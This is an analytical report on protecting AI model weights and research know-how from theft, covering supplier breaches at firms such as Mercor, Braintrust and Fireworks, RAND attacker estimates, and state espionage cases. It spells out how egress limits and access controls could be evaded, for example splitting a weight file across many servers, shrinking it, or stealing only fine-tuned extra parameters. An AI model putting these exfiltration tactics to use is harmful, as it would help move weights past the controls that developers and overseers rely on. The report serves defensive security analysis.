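The table reflects that companies use the two assets differently. Support agents, billing clerks, marketing tools and analytics firms all need some of the customer records, so copies end up in many places. Many of the people who open them every day earn little.

Millions of people can use a model without having a copy of its weights. The developer's own researchers can often work the same way, by sending the model requests. That makes it practical to keep weights only on servers, as RAND's second security level requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule removes whole categories of attack on laptops and other personal devices.

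There can still be a fair number of servers to protect. RAND's earlier work distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation on a customer's premises. Each data centre that runs a popular model needs a copy of the weights, so the number of places to protect tends to grow with sales. The 2026 report includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its attack vectors. For example, if a researcher leaves an old version of the weights in a forgotten storage account, that creates a path to them that a list of vendors would not show.

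### How long a copy takes to leave

File size separates the two assets further. The time to send a model out over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ rate in bits per second

A model's weights are made up of learned numbers called parameters. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a good speed for an office connection, transferring it would take about 22 hours. At the same speed, a file of 100,000 customer records at 5 kilobytes each, or 500 megabytes in total, would take 40 seconds.

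The table also includes two other speeds and a 5-gigabyte archive of source code, the amount the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral.

| | At 3 megabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 customer records (500 MB) | 22 minutes | 40 seconds | under a second |
| Archive of source code (5 GB) | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
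| Weights of a trillion-parameter model (1 TB) | 31 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

The weights take 2,000 times as long to transfer as the records at any given speed, but that helps the defender only if it leaves time to notice the transfer. On a fast data-centre link, the weights take 13 minutes, which may not be long enough for an alarm to reach anyone. Their size becomes a real defence when someone deliberately limits outbound bandwidth.

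A thief can also shrink the file by rounding each number to half a byte, which halves the transfer time but usually lowers quality somewhat. A more serious exception affects inference providers. Some companies customise an open-weight model by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original ones alone. The thief can download the original legally and needs to steal only the extra numbers. If they are 1 per cent of the size of a 1-terabyte model, copying them out takes about 13 minutes at office speed. They are then worth nearly as much as the whole model and are about as easy to move as a customer database.

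### Limits on what can leave

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists some of the more than 100 security controls that the company added when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. The least conventional is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. It is meant to make the weights harder to steal by taking advantage of their size. Unusual traffic can trigger an alarm, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic called the first version preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the cap so low that a thief who had otherwise taken over its systems would still find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. It also said that the work had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other kinds of intrusion.

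The right cap depends on how quickly the developer expects to catch a thief. If it is confident it can do so within 30 days, a cap of 3 megabits a second is barely low enough to protect the 1-terabyte model. The same cap would let a thief copy the 100,000 customer records in 22 minutes, so it offers almost no protection for the kind of data criminals usually take.

Any cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers. A server that sends 500 people 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, sends 100 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need 116 days to copy the one-terabyte weight file, so a cap near the server's normal traffic works well. But a large service might have 1,000 such servers, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different part of the file from each and finish in under three hours, without any server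 exceeding its cap. To detect this, the developer would have to monitor total traffic across the servers or check that the outgoing data looks like text.

A second control covers the people who can open the weights. At Anthropic, any employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Bribing one engineer or stealing a password should therefore not be enough to reach the weights. If an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of recruiting any given employee, the chance of recruiting two particular employees would be 0.25 per cent, assuming independence. In practice, the attacker might not need to recruit the second person, because a colleague who routinely approves sensible requests may also approve one that only looks sensible.

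Requiring a second person's approval also restricts only access by people. The servers that run the model have to load the weights automatically, so malicious code on those servers would not need that approval. Anthropic addresses this gap by requiring extra reviews for some software changes and cryptographic signatures that show who made them, and by scanning outside components for known problems. These measures matter most for the open-source route, where the attacker's code arrives with the developer's permission.

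Confidential computing is meant to protect weights from whoever runs the machine, including a cloud host's administrators. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the processor. The developer's systems release the key only after checking a signed statement from the chip showing that the approved software is running there. The host's staff can switch the machine off, but they should not be able to read the weights in its memory. The protection can fail if the approved software or the chip itself has a flaw. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the introduction of confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. This ranking is a recommendation and doesn't show that a particular host already uses it.

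### Terabytes that left a vendor

These protections work only at firms that have installed them. Thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes from the recruitment and data firm Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware. That is four times the size of the model in the example, and transferring it at 100 megabits a second would take under four days. Criminals can evidently move this much data when a vendor isn't watching for large transfers. The claim that weights are too big to steal applies only to the developer's own network, and it needs checking again at every other firm that holds a copy.

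Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include approval before deployment, code review by several people, protection against insiders and access logs. The examples do not include an egress limit, although "equivalent" may cover it. The omission matters because a partner's copy of the weights would be as useful to a thief as Anthropic's own.

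Smaller companies that host private models with an inference provider may have no comparable agreement. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks' statement of 9 November 2026 listed model weights among the compromised data. One of the company's two October breaches came through a cloud firm that hosted Fireworks' development machines, so a customer that had checked Fireworks carefully would still have depended on a company it had no contract with.

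The size of the weights also doesn't stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building, because a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. If a cloud host's technician can read the weights and plug in a drive, a bribe could still work much as it did at Coinbase's support centre, even with a cap on network traffic. Preventing this kind of theft requires encryption and searches at the door.

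### Know-how leaks more like customer data

Size protects a developer's research know-how much less than it protects model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts for their report, which RAND published on 20 July 2026. They defined "algorithmic insights" as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, or a trick that takes a few sentences to explain. They saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The central idea behind the transformer architecture, which language models use, is one of the most valuable insights ever, yet it is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, which no egress limit would catch.

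The report lists 44 attack vectors, including six that it adds to RAND's list for weights. Among the six are drawing secrets out of people in conversation, risks from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. On reading screens, the report cites experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries. Friendly hackers obtained sensitive information by looking in 91 per cent of their attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiments are old and the companies were not necessarily AI developers, but a glance at a screen can be enough to copy a short method.

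The experts judged several ways of stealing know-how to be feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, deceiving employees and compromising software components. Criminals use the same methods to steal customer data. Many vendors that have no weights still have know-how, because researchers discuss their work in chat tools and keep their code with outside services. Past thefts of customer data are therefore a better guide to how a developer might lose its know-how than its weights.

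The Mistral theft followed a familiar criminal pattern. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered 450 code repositories to a single buyer for a negotiable price of about $25,000, invited Mistral to buy them, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid. Mistral said that the material did not come from its core repositories, which may explain the low price. A shortage of buyers may also explain it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. A fraudster, by contrast, can use a customer's phone number the same day. The methods used to steal customer data also work well for stealing know-how, but the frequency of customer data theft may not predict how often know-how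 is stolen.

Developers may also choose to protect know-how less than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company could reasonably protect its weights to the fourth security level and its insights only to the second, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Criminals would then have a fair chance of stealing the code but very little chance of stealing the weights. A series of code thefts from such a company would therefore be poor evidence that its weights would be stolen next.

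Information stolen from one vendor can still help an attacker reach the weights later. According to Tom's Hardware, the people who got into Claude Mythos worked out its online location partly from Anthropic's naming conventions, which they had learned from the Mercor breach. TeamPCP claimed that its Mistral files included code for delivering models. Such code can show where a company stores its weights and which accounts can read them. Counting each vendor separately therefore understates the risk from an attacker who learns these details from one vendor and then breaks into another.

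## What break-ins at AI companies' suppliers have reached

In 2026, outsiders broke into at least five suppliers to the AI industry. Only one of these break-ins, at the inference provider Fireworks AI, is known to have reached model weights, and those weights were incomplete.

Each of the three answers implies a different pattern in these cases. If little transfers, criminals who break into a supplier should steal customer records, passwords and keys, but rarely get near weights. If transfer is partial, break-ins should succeed at suppliers of all kinds, but expose weights only at suppliers that hold them. If transfer is strong, access should keep leading into systems that somebody thought were separate, and eventually to weights. Some cases fit two of these patterns. Five publicised cases are also not a representative sample, so they can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

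### Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor recruits people to write and grade training material for AI developers. In spring 2026, attackers reportedly breached it through LiteLLM, a free software component that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. A tampered component reaches every company that installs it, so the attackers may not have targeted Mercor specifically. They allegedly took 4 terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware. Their motive was probably money, because data like this can be used for extortion or resold.

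Nobody is known to have found model weights among the Mercor files. But Meta reportedly paused its contracts with Mercor, which suggests it was worried about more than the contractors' personal details. The instructions a developer gives to the people who grade its training examples reveal a good deal about how it trains its models, so the case looks like a loss of know-how.

In April 2026, within weeks of the Mercor breach, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, through an Anthropic vendor's environment. They guessed where to find the model online partly from naming conventions exposed in the breach, and a contractor reportedly helped them. They were reportedly not after money.

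This is good evidence for one part of the strong-transfer argument. The contractor's login from one supplier, combined with naming conventions from another, gave access to something Anthropic had deliberately restricted.

It is much weaker evidence about weights, because the group could only send requests to the model and read its answers. To copy the weights, the group would have needed a flaw in the server or an account with access to the storage behind it.

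### OpenAI's forum and the keys at Braintrust

Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI through its forum software in July 2026 and reached employees' accounts and internal code, but not model weights. They were working under a bug bounty programme, where researchers normally stop once they have demonstrated a flaw. A criminal with the same access would probably have searched the code and email for passwords and tried them elsewhere.

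That makes it hard to draw a conclusion from the researchers' not reaching weights. If a criminal group spends a month inside a company without finding weights, that is some evidence that they are hard to reach from a foothold, but if researchers stop after three days because they have proved their point, we don't know whether they could have reached them by continuing. The forum case should raise the estimated chance of attackers gaining a foothold and leave the estimated chance of their getting from there to the weights roughly unchanged.

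Braintrust sells software that companies use to test and monitor their AI applications. In May 2026, a breach exposed API keys that its customers had stored with it. An API key is a password that a program uses to identify itself to another company's service. Thieves can easily resell such keys, so the motive was probably money here too.

How close a stolen key gets a thief to model weights depends on the service it unlocks. A key to a closed model lets the thief send requests at the owner's expense, which is the basis of LLMjacking. A key to a service that stores models may let the thief download a company's private ones. Braintrust's customers would mostly have needed to store keys for sending requests, since the software has to query a model to test it. On that assumption, the case roughly fits the view that financially motivated breaches predict little about risks to weights, because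 the criminals took keys that they could sell quickly but that mostly gave no access to weights.

### Fireworks' first account

Fireworks is a different kind of supplier because it hosts other companies' models. Bordeaux's investor profile, *Fireworks AI* (2026), says customers can upload their own models, customise them and run them there. Fireworks was also a large company, with more than 10,000 customers and a valuation of $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

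On 6 October, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and contained keys that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October. David (2026), a security engineer, reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests and answers passing through its servers). He adds that Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got the credentials.

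Anyone comparing the three answers in mid-October would have grouped Fireworks with Braintrust, as a case of criminals stealing keys from a company that also happened to hold model weights.

The breach also exposed data at Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks began containing the breach, someone used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there. David reports that Uber's alerts never fired. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Inc. Russia reports that nearly 150,000 drivers were affected.

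An AI developer that lets a partner host its model in a separate cloud environment would depend on the partner's credentials in the same way. Fireworks' warning came about two days after the intruder used Uber's environment. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could copy about 2 terabytes in that time, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Uber lost personal records and no weights, but a developer with no limit on outgoing data would have had no more time to react than Uber did.

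### The 9 November update

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and published a much longer list of losses on 9 November. The intruder had reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the company, as quoted by Claims Journal.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) gives the most detailed description. The exposed data included the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources, along with billing addresses, invoices and account balances. A few customers also had keys, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights exposed. The intruder could not have taken payment card numbers because Fireworks does not store them.

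The update also disclosed a separate break-in. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder used that provider to get onto the machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the day it happened and reports that it saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

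The sources differ on which break-in exposed the weights. Claims Journal links them to the early October break-in. Inc. Russia describes only the events of 23 and 24 October and then lists weights among the compromised data, while 杨 gives a single list of compromised data for both break-ins. Claims Journal's version is probably more reliable, because it quotes the bulletin directly and links the weights to a particular investigation.

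The date of the exposure matters because it helps identify the attacker. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks said that evidence linked a cybercriminal group to the early October incident, but did not say who was responsible for the later one. David and 杨 both attribute the whole campaign to a financially motivated group that steals access to models. The bulletin, as quoted by Greig, refers to "the unauthorized third party" on 24 October, which suggests the same intruder but does not name one. If the weights were exposed in early October, as seems likely, a financially motivated group reached them. If they were exposed only on 24 October, the case for calling it a criminal breach is weaker, although nothing in these accounts points to a state.

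### Whose weights, and how incomplete

None of these accounts identifies the customers whose weights were exposed. Uber, Notion and Cursor are the best-known companies affected, but they have reported losing only driver's licence data, chat transcripts, and coding records and credentials. Fireworks mostly serves open models, so the weights probably came from customised versions of them, although a customer could have uploaded its own model. The weights could have come from a start-up's abandoned experiment or the main product of a company worth billions. None of the accounts suggests that they came from a closed frontier model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

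The accounts also do not define "incomplete," and its possible meanings have very different implications for the last step of the chain, removing a usable copy.

- **An unfinished training run.** Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, while it is still training. A checkpoint is a working model. If a company customises an open model in 1,000 training steps, the checkpoint from step 800 may perform almost as well as the final version, because most of the improvement usually comes early.
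- **Missing files.** A large model is normally split across many files. Suppose a 1-terabyte model is stored in 200 files of 5 gigabytes each and a thief gets 180 of them. The software will not run what is left. But if the model is a customised version of an open one, the thief might be able to fill the gaps with files from the public original and get something that works, though less well than the real thing.
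- **An interrupted copy.** The weights on Fireworks' systems may have been whole, and the intruder may have read or copied only part of them. That would say more about how quickly Fireworks reacted than about how valuable the model was.

杨's Chinese term means "unfinished", and the Bloomberg report relayed by UNN described partially created models. Both descriptions fit a training run best, but they are paraphrases. The wording Claims Journal quotes from the bulletin fits all three possibilities.

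Some coverage, including Inc. Russia and the headline of Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026), lists weights without calling them incomplete. A reader who saw only these would think that criminals had reached finished models, which the evidence does not show.

It is also unclear whether anyone copied the weights. David writes that the attacker "reached" them. 杨 describes the data as illegally accessed in the text and as leaked in a heading. Greig uses "stole" for billing information and secrets but does not mention weights. In the four-step chain, the intruder gained a foothold and found a path to some weights, but whether they completed the last step is unknown. If a customer had trained only a small set of extra numbers on top of an open model, the intruder could have copied the file out in minutes.

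### How the losses spread and the accounts changed

Fireworks' customers learned only gradually what had happened. Notion, which makes workplace software, got its first warning on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the break-in through the cloud provider and almost four weeks after Fireworks found the earlier one. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the developers initially believed the breach involved only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there on the morning of 3 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and two days later the list of compromised data was final. The attackers had obtained transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the transcripts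 came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be linked to anyone.

Notion's first estimate lasted four days, and Fireworks' statement about customers' models lasted a month. Neither company was necessarily careless or dishonest, because "no evidence of access" describes only what investigators have found so far, and early in an investigation they have not examined much. The same caution applies to every other company's report of no access to weights. An analyst who recorded Fireworks on 9 October as a breach that had not reached weights would have had to correct the entry on 9 November. The investigation was still open then, and 杨 reports that Fireworks did not rule out finding further effects.

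Fireworks said that its inference service keeps no prompts or answers by default, and that it had no evidence that any had leaked from there. Notion's transcripts don't necessarily contradict this, because Notion had sent them to Fireworks for classification and kept files on its systems. Deleting data promptly is a good defence for prompts, but it doesn't work for weights, because an inference provider needs them again for the next question.

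A key exposed by Fireworks led an intruder to Cursor's business tools. The intruder then used a stolen internal credential to plant a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. The extension was there for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 people received it. Network Security Magazine reports that it tried to install a hidden way for the attacker to log in to users' computers remotely. Nobody has reported that the attacker broke into Anthropic's own systems.

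Programmers install such extensions, and some of them work for companies that have model weights. If one of the 5,000 had been an engineer at an AI developer, a key lost by an inference provider could have given a criminal a foothold inside that developer, even if the developer had never dealt with the provider. There is no sign that this happened, and at a careful company the engineer's computer would still have been several steps from the weights.

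Uber, Notion and Cursor each trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

### What the Fireworks case changes

The group behind the early October break-in apparently wanted to steal and resell keys to models. Da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that nobody has publicly claimed responsibility, so this account of the motive comes from Fireworks and its investigators. If that account is right, the intruders came across weights while looking for something else. That should worry the affected customers more than a long, deliberate search would have, because a thief who wanted the weights and had the same access would probably have reached them at least as easily.

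The strong-transfer argument works fairly well for these customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state service had a 50 per cent chance of trying to steal one customer's model through Fireworks, a 50 per cent chance of getting similar credentials, and a 50 per cent chance of taking a usable copy once it reached the weights. If the customer had put the chance of finding a path to the weights at 5 per cent, it would have estimated the total risk at about 0.6 per cent. But the path was open to anyone with those credentials, so the customer should have put that chance close to 100 per cent and the total risk at about 12.5 per cent, twenty times as high.

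The case is weaker evidence about other inference providers. Suppose a developer that uses a different provider has based its estimate on what amounts to 20 earlier break-ins at such firms, one of which reached weights. That gives a 5 per cent chance that a break-in opens a path to weights. Adding Fireworks makes it two in 21, or about 9.5 per cent. The estimate nearly doubles, which is a substantial change for one case, but it remains low because the other provider may separate its systems better. Real experience covers far fewer than 20 break-ins at inference providers, so a sensible developer would treat either figure as rough and ask its own provider how it stores customers' models.

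Other platforms that host AI applications had break-ins at about the same time. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 affected platforms between October and early November, according to Infobae, and could not tie them all to one group or one flaw. In the public reports, the attackers typically targeted stored passwords and keys. Northflank, one of the platforms, told its customers to assume that all their environment variables were compromised. This fits the view that the criminals wanted keys and that weights were incidental. It does not show that the weights on the other platforms were safe, since some platforms may not have held any weights and others were still investigating.

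After the break-ins, Fireworks withdrew unnecessary high-level permissions and tightened access between its systems. 杨 also reports that it temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some services, and moved certain training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. If these changes work, an intruder with similar credentials will have a harder time reaching unfinished models, so the 100 per cent figure applies only to October 2026. The changes also suggest that a provider can make models considerably harder to reach once it has a reason to, and that a customer could reasonably have asked for the isolation before the break-ins.

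### Which answer each case favours

The table lists the two break-ins at Fireworks separately because the intruders got in by different routes and the evidence linking a criminal group to the earlier one is stronger.

| Case | Way in | Apparent motive | What the intruders reached | Weights? | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, spring 2026 | Open-source component | Probably money | Allegedly about 4 terabytes of files | None known | Partial |
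| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Vendor environment, with a contractor's help and leaked naming conventions | Reportedly not money | Use of a restricted model | No | Strong for access, little for weights |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | Breach of a supplier that stored keys | Probably money | Customers' API keys | None known | Little |
| OpenAI forum, July 2026 | Flaw in another company's forum software | Bug bounty | Employees' accounts and internal code | No, but the researchers stopped | Partial |
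| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Internal credentials | Resale of access to models | Keys, billing information, datasets | Incomplete weights for a few customers; copying unclear | Partial overall, strong for those customers |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Cloud provider hosting development machines | Reportedly the same, on weaker evidence | Development machines, files with some customer data | Unclear | Partial |

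Overall, the cases fit partial transfer best. Outsiders got in in every case, by quite different methods, but they are known to have reached weights at only one supplier, which customers use to train and run models. Little transfer fits the Braintrust case and remains a reasonable guide for suppliers that have no weights, but not for those that do. Strong transfer is right that initial access leads to further access in ways that companies fail to anticipate, as it did from Mercor to Mythos and from Fireworks to Cursor's users. However, the further access is not known to have reached weights in either case.

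But partial transfer has an advantage in this comparison because it predicts less than the other two and is harder to contradict. The theft of a frontier model through a breach at a support firm would be strong evidence against it. So would a long series of well-investigated break-ins at inference providers in which intruders looked for weights and never reached any, since that would suggest that even the suppliers closest to the weights are poor places to steal them from.

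It is unclear whether the intruder at Fireworks took a working checkpoint, and this is the most useful missing fact about the case. If so, a financially motivated group has already completed every step after the attempt for at least one customised model. If the intruder only saw files in a directory, they found a path to weights but didn't steal any.

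## Whether state services use the same routes as criminals

The group that reached unfinished weights at Fireworks apparently wanted keys it could resell. Its success is evidence of a risk from intelligence services only if they would also break in through a supplier, which is an assumption of the strong-transfer argument. State services do break in through suppliers, often with the same kinds of stolen keys and passwords that criminals use. They also have methods that criminals rarely use, and better vendor security does little to stop most of them.

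### Aims, money and patience

A criminal group has to turn what it steals into money and usually doesn't care whose data it is, so if one company is hard to rob, it can try another. A state service with orders to get a particular model can't take a customer list instead, although a rival that only wants similar abilities might settle for distillation, training its own model on the target's answers. Being better protected than other companies can therefore deter many criminals from attacking a developer, but it helps much less against a state that wants that developer's model.

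RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations (OC4) a year. At $10 million each, the top of the OC4 budget, 100 operations would cost $1 billion. The real cost is probably lower because, as RAND points out, states reuse their tools. If a state service pays $500,000 for an unknown flaw in a web browser and uses it on 50 targets, the flaw costs $10,000 per target. A criminal group that bought it for a single job would have to recover the full $500,000 from that job.

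Criminals and state services also tend to differ in how much they mind being noticed, though there are exceptions on both sides. An extortionist has to announce the theft to get paid, which is how Coinbase learned that its cases of misconduct were one campaign. A spy normally wants the victim never to find out. But thieves who resell access to AI models need to stay quiet too, because the owner will cancel a stolen key once the bill arrives. And a state that has copied a model's weights may not care much about discovery afterwards, since the developer can't recall the copy.

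States have some capabilities that money alone can't buy. RAND's definition of an OC4 operation includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. Hardware tampering is less exclusive to states, because a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

### RAND's estimates for each attacker

RAND scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Each score represents a 20-percentage-point range for the probability that one attacker of that grade succeeds against one average technology company. The table gives some of the scores as these ranges.

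| Method | Amateurs (OC1) | Professionals, moderate effort (OC2) | Crime syndicates, insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with access to information | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Services and equipment the company uses | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Outside code built into the company's software | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
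| Deceiving employees | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or extorting employees | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Planting a portable device | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Getting past physical access controls | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

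On these estimates, states are better than criminals at attacking through suppliers, but criminals can do it too. Using the midpoint of each band, a top-priority state operation is about 2.3 times as likely as a crime syndicate to succeed through a vendor with access to information, and about 1.3 times as likely to succeed through outside code. It is at least four times as likely to succeed in placing a candidate in a job. Crime syndicates and standard state operations have the same score for bribery, which is consistent with the bribery at Coinbase's support centres.

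By the scores in RAND's table, nine methods are feasible only for states, though its text gives the number as eight. They include armed break-ins, reading secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions, and putting pressure on a whole organisation. None of the nine is a supply-chain attack, so most of the state methods that a developer can't learn about from criminal breaches don't go through its vendors.

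The estimates are expert judgements from 2024. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the methods. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than an average, and RAND discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. Opinions varied widely on supply-chain and human methods, the two groups that matter most here, and varied more on states than on criminals. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its grade, so a typical extortion group may be worse at bribery than the table indicates.

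The scores can't go straight into the four-step chain either. They already include the attacker's willingness to use the method if needed, so multiplying them by a separate estimate of whether the attacker would try would partly double-count that uncertainty.

### Two espionage groups and their victims' suppliers

In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with belonging to a hacking group known as APT10. According to the indictment, they worked with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2014, the group broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems remotely, and used their access to enter clients' networks and steal business secrets. The breach of one provider affected clients in at least 12 countries. These are accusations, but the British government and several others also publicly blamed the group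 at the time.

A managed service provider has much more access than a support centre. It often holds its clients' administrator passwords, so an intruder may be able to read whatever a client stores without further steps. APT10 seems to have targeted these providers for that reason. This is one reason not to expect a state to start with a bribed support agent simply because criminals did.

In March 2025, Microsoft described a more recent campaign by Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. Since late 2024, Microsoft had seen the group use stolen API keys and credentials from firms that manage privileged logins, cloud applications or cloud data to break into the systems of those firms' customers. The group also searched public code repositories for company passwords left there, which takes no special resources.

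The US Treasury lost data in a similar way. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a state-linked hacker used a stolen key to reach unclassified Treasury data, and that investigators linked the attack to a compromised API key at BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-access software. The criminals who broke into Braintrust in May 2026 also took API keys. The two thefts differed in what the keys gave access to and what the thieves wanted from it.

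These cases support the premise that a state will go through a supplier to reach something valuable, but they are poor evidence of how often states prefer that route. When an attack on a supplier affects 50 clients, each of them has a chance to notice it. If that chance is an independent 5 per cent for each client, the probability that at least one notices is about 92 per cent. A spy employed by a single company may face only a 5 per cent chance of being noticed. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of state espionage that goes through suppliers. None of these cases is known to have involved model weights.

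### North Korea's thefts for money

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. Like the Coinbase theft of the same year, this one went through a supplier, but the method was far harder to carry out. The supplier, Safe, made the software Bybit used to approve large transfers. According to Safe, the attackers compromised a developer's laptop on 4 February and used it to get into the company's cloud account. They added code to Safe's website that acted only on Bybit's transfers. Bybit's staff then approved a transaction that looked routine but gave the thieves control of the wallet.

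The thieves completed all four steps of the chain in 17 days. Cryptocurrency can be transferred in seconds, so it was much easier to get out than a terabyte of weights would be. Still, the case shows that attackers can use a supplier's laptop to reach a client's most valuable asset when the client relies on that supplier's software to protect it.

Bybit also shows that a developer can't judge how capable an intruder was from a financial motive alone. People tend to picture financially motivated attackers as less skilled and less patient than spies, but North Korea steals for money with a government's resources. By some accounts, it uses the proceeds to fund weapons programmes. Sorting breaches by motive would put Bybit next to Coinbase, although the Bybit attack resembled a state operation in everything except its purpose.

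North Korea also places workers in foreign companies. They apply for remote technical jobs under false or stolen identities, often as contractors, and much of their pay goes to the North Korean government. According to the US Justice Department, an Arizona woman helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and bring in over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In another case, prosecutors said a North Korean scheme had given someone abroad access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI has warned that some of the workers copy their employers' code and demand a ransom for it.

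RAND gave a crime syndicate at most a 20 per cent chance of placing a candidate. North Korea places workers almost as a business, and it can do so through a vendor, because a staffing firm may supply a contractor when neither the firm nor its client knows who he is. Most of the companies that hired these workers probably vetted them less carefully than a frontier developer would for a job with access to weights. Still, a staffing firm that checks identity documents now has to guard against a government as well as the occasional dishonest applicant.

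### The theft at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential designs, so he didn't need to go through a vendor. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* relays US prosecutors' account that he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The article doesn't mention model weights.

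While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he promoted Zhisuan in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's order, which concerns what Ding knew between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme later in 2023.

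On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

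Google could not have learned about Ding from any record of vendor breaches, and stricter vendors would not have stopped him. A limit on outbound data designed to protect weights probably wouldn't have caught him either, because more than 2,000 pages of documents can fit into a few megabytes and he spread the uploads over a year.

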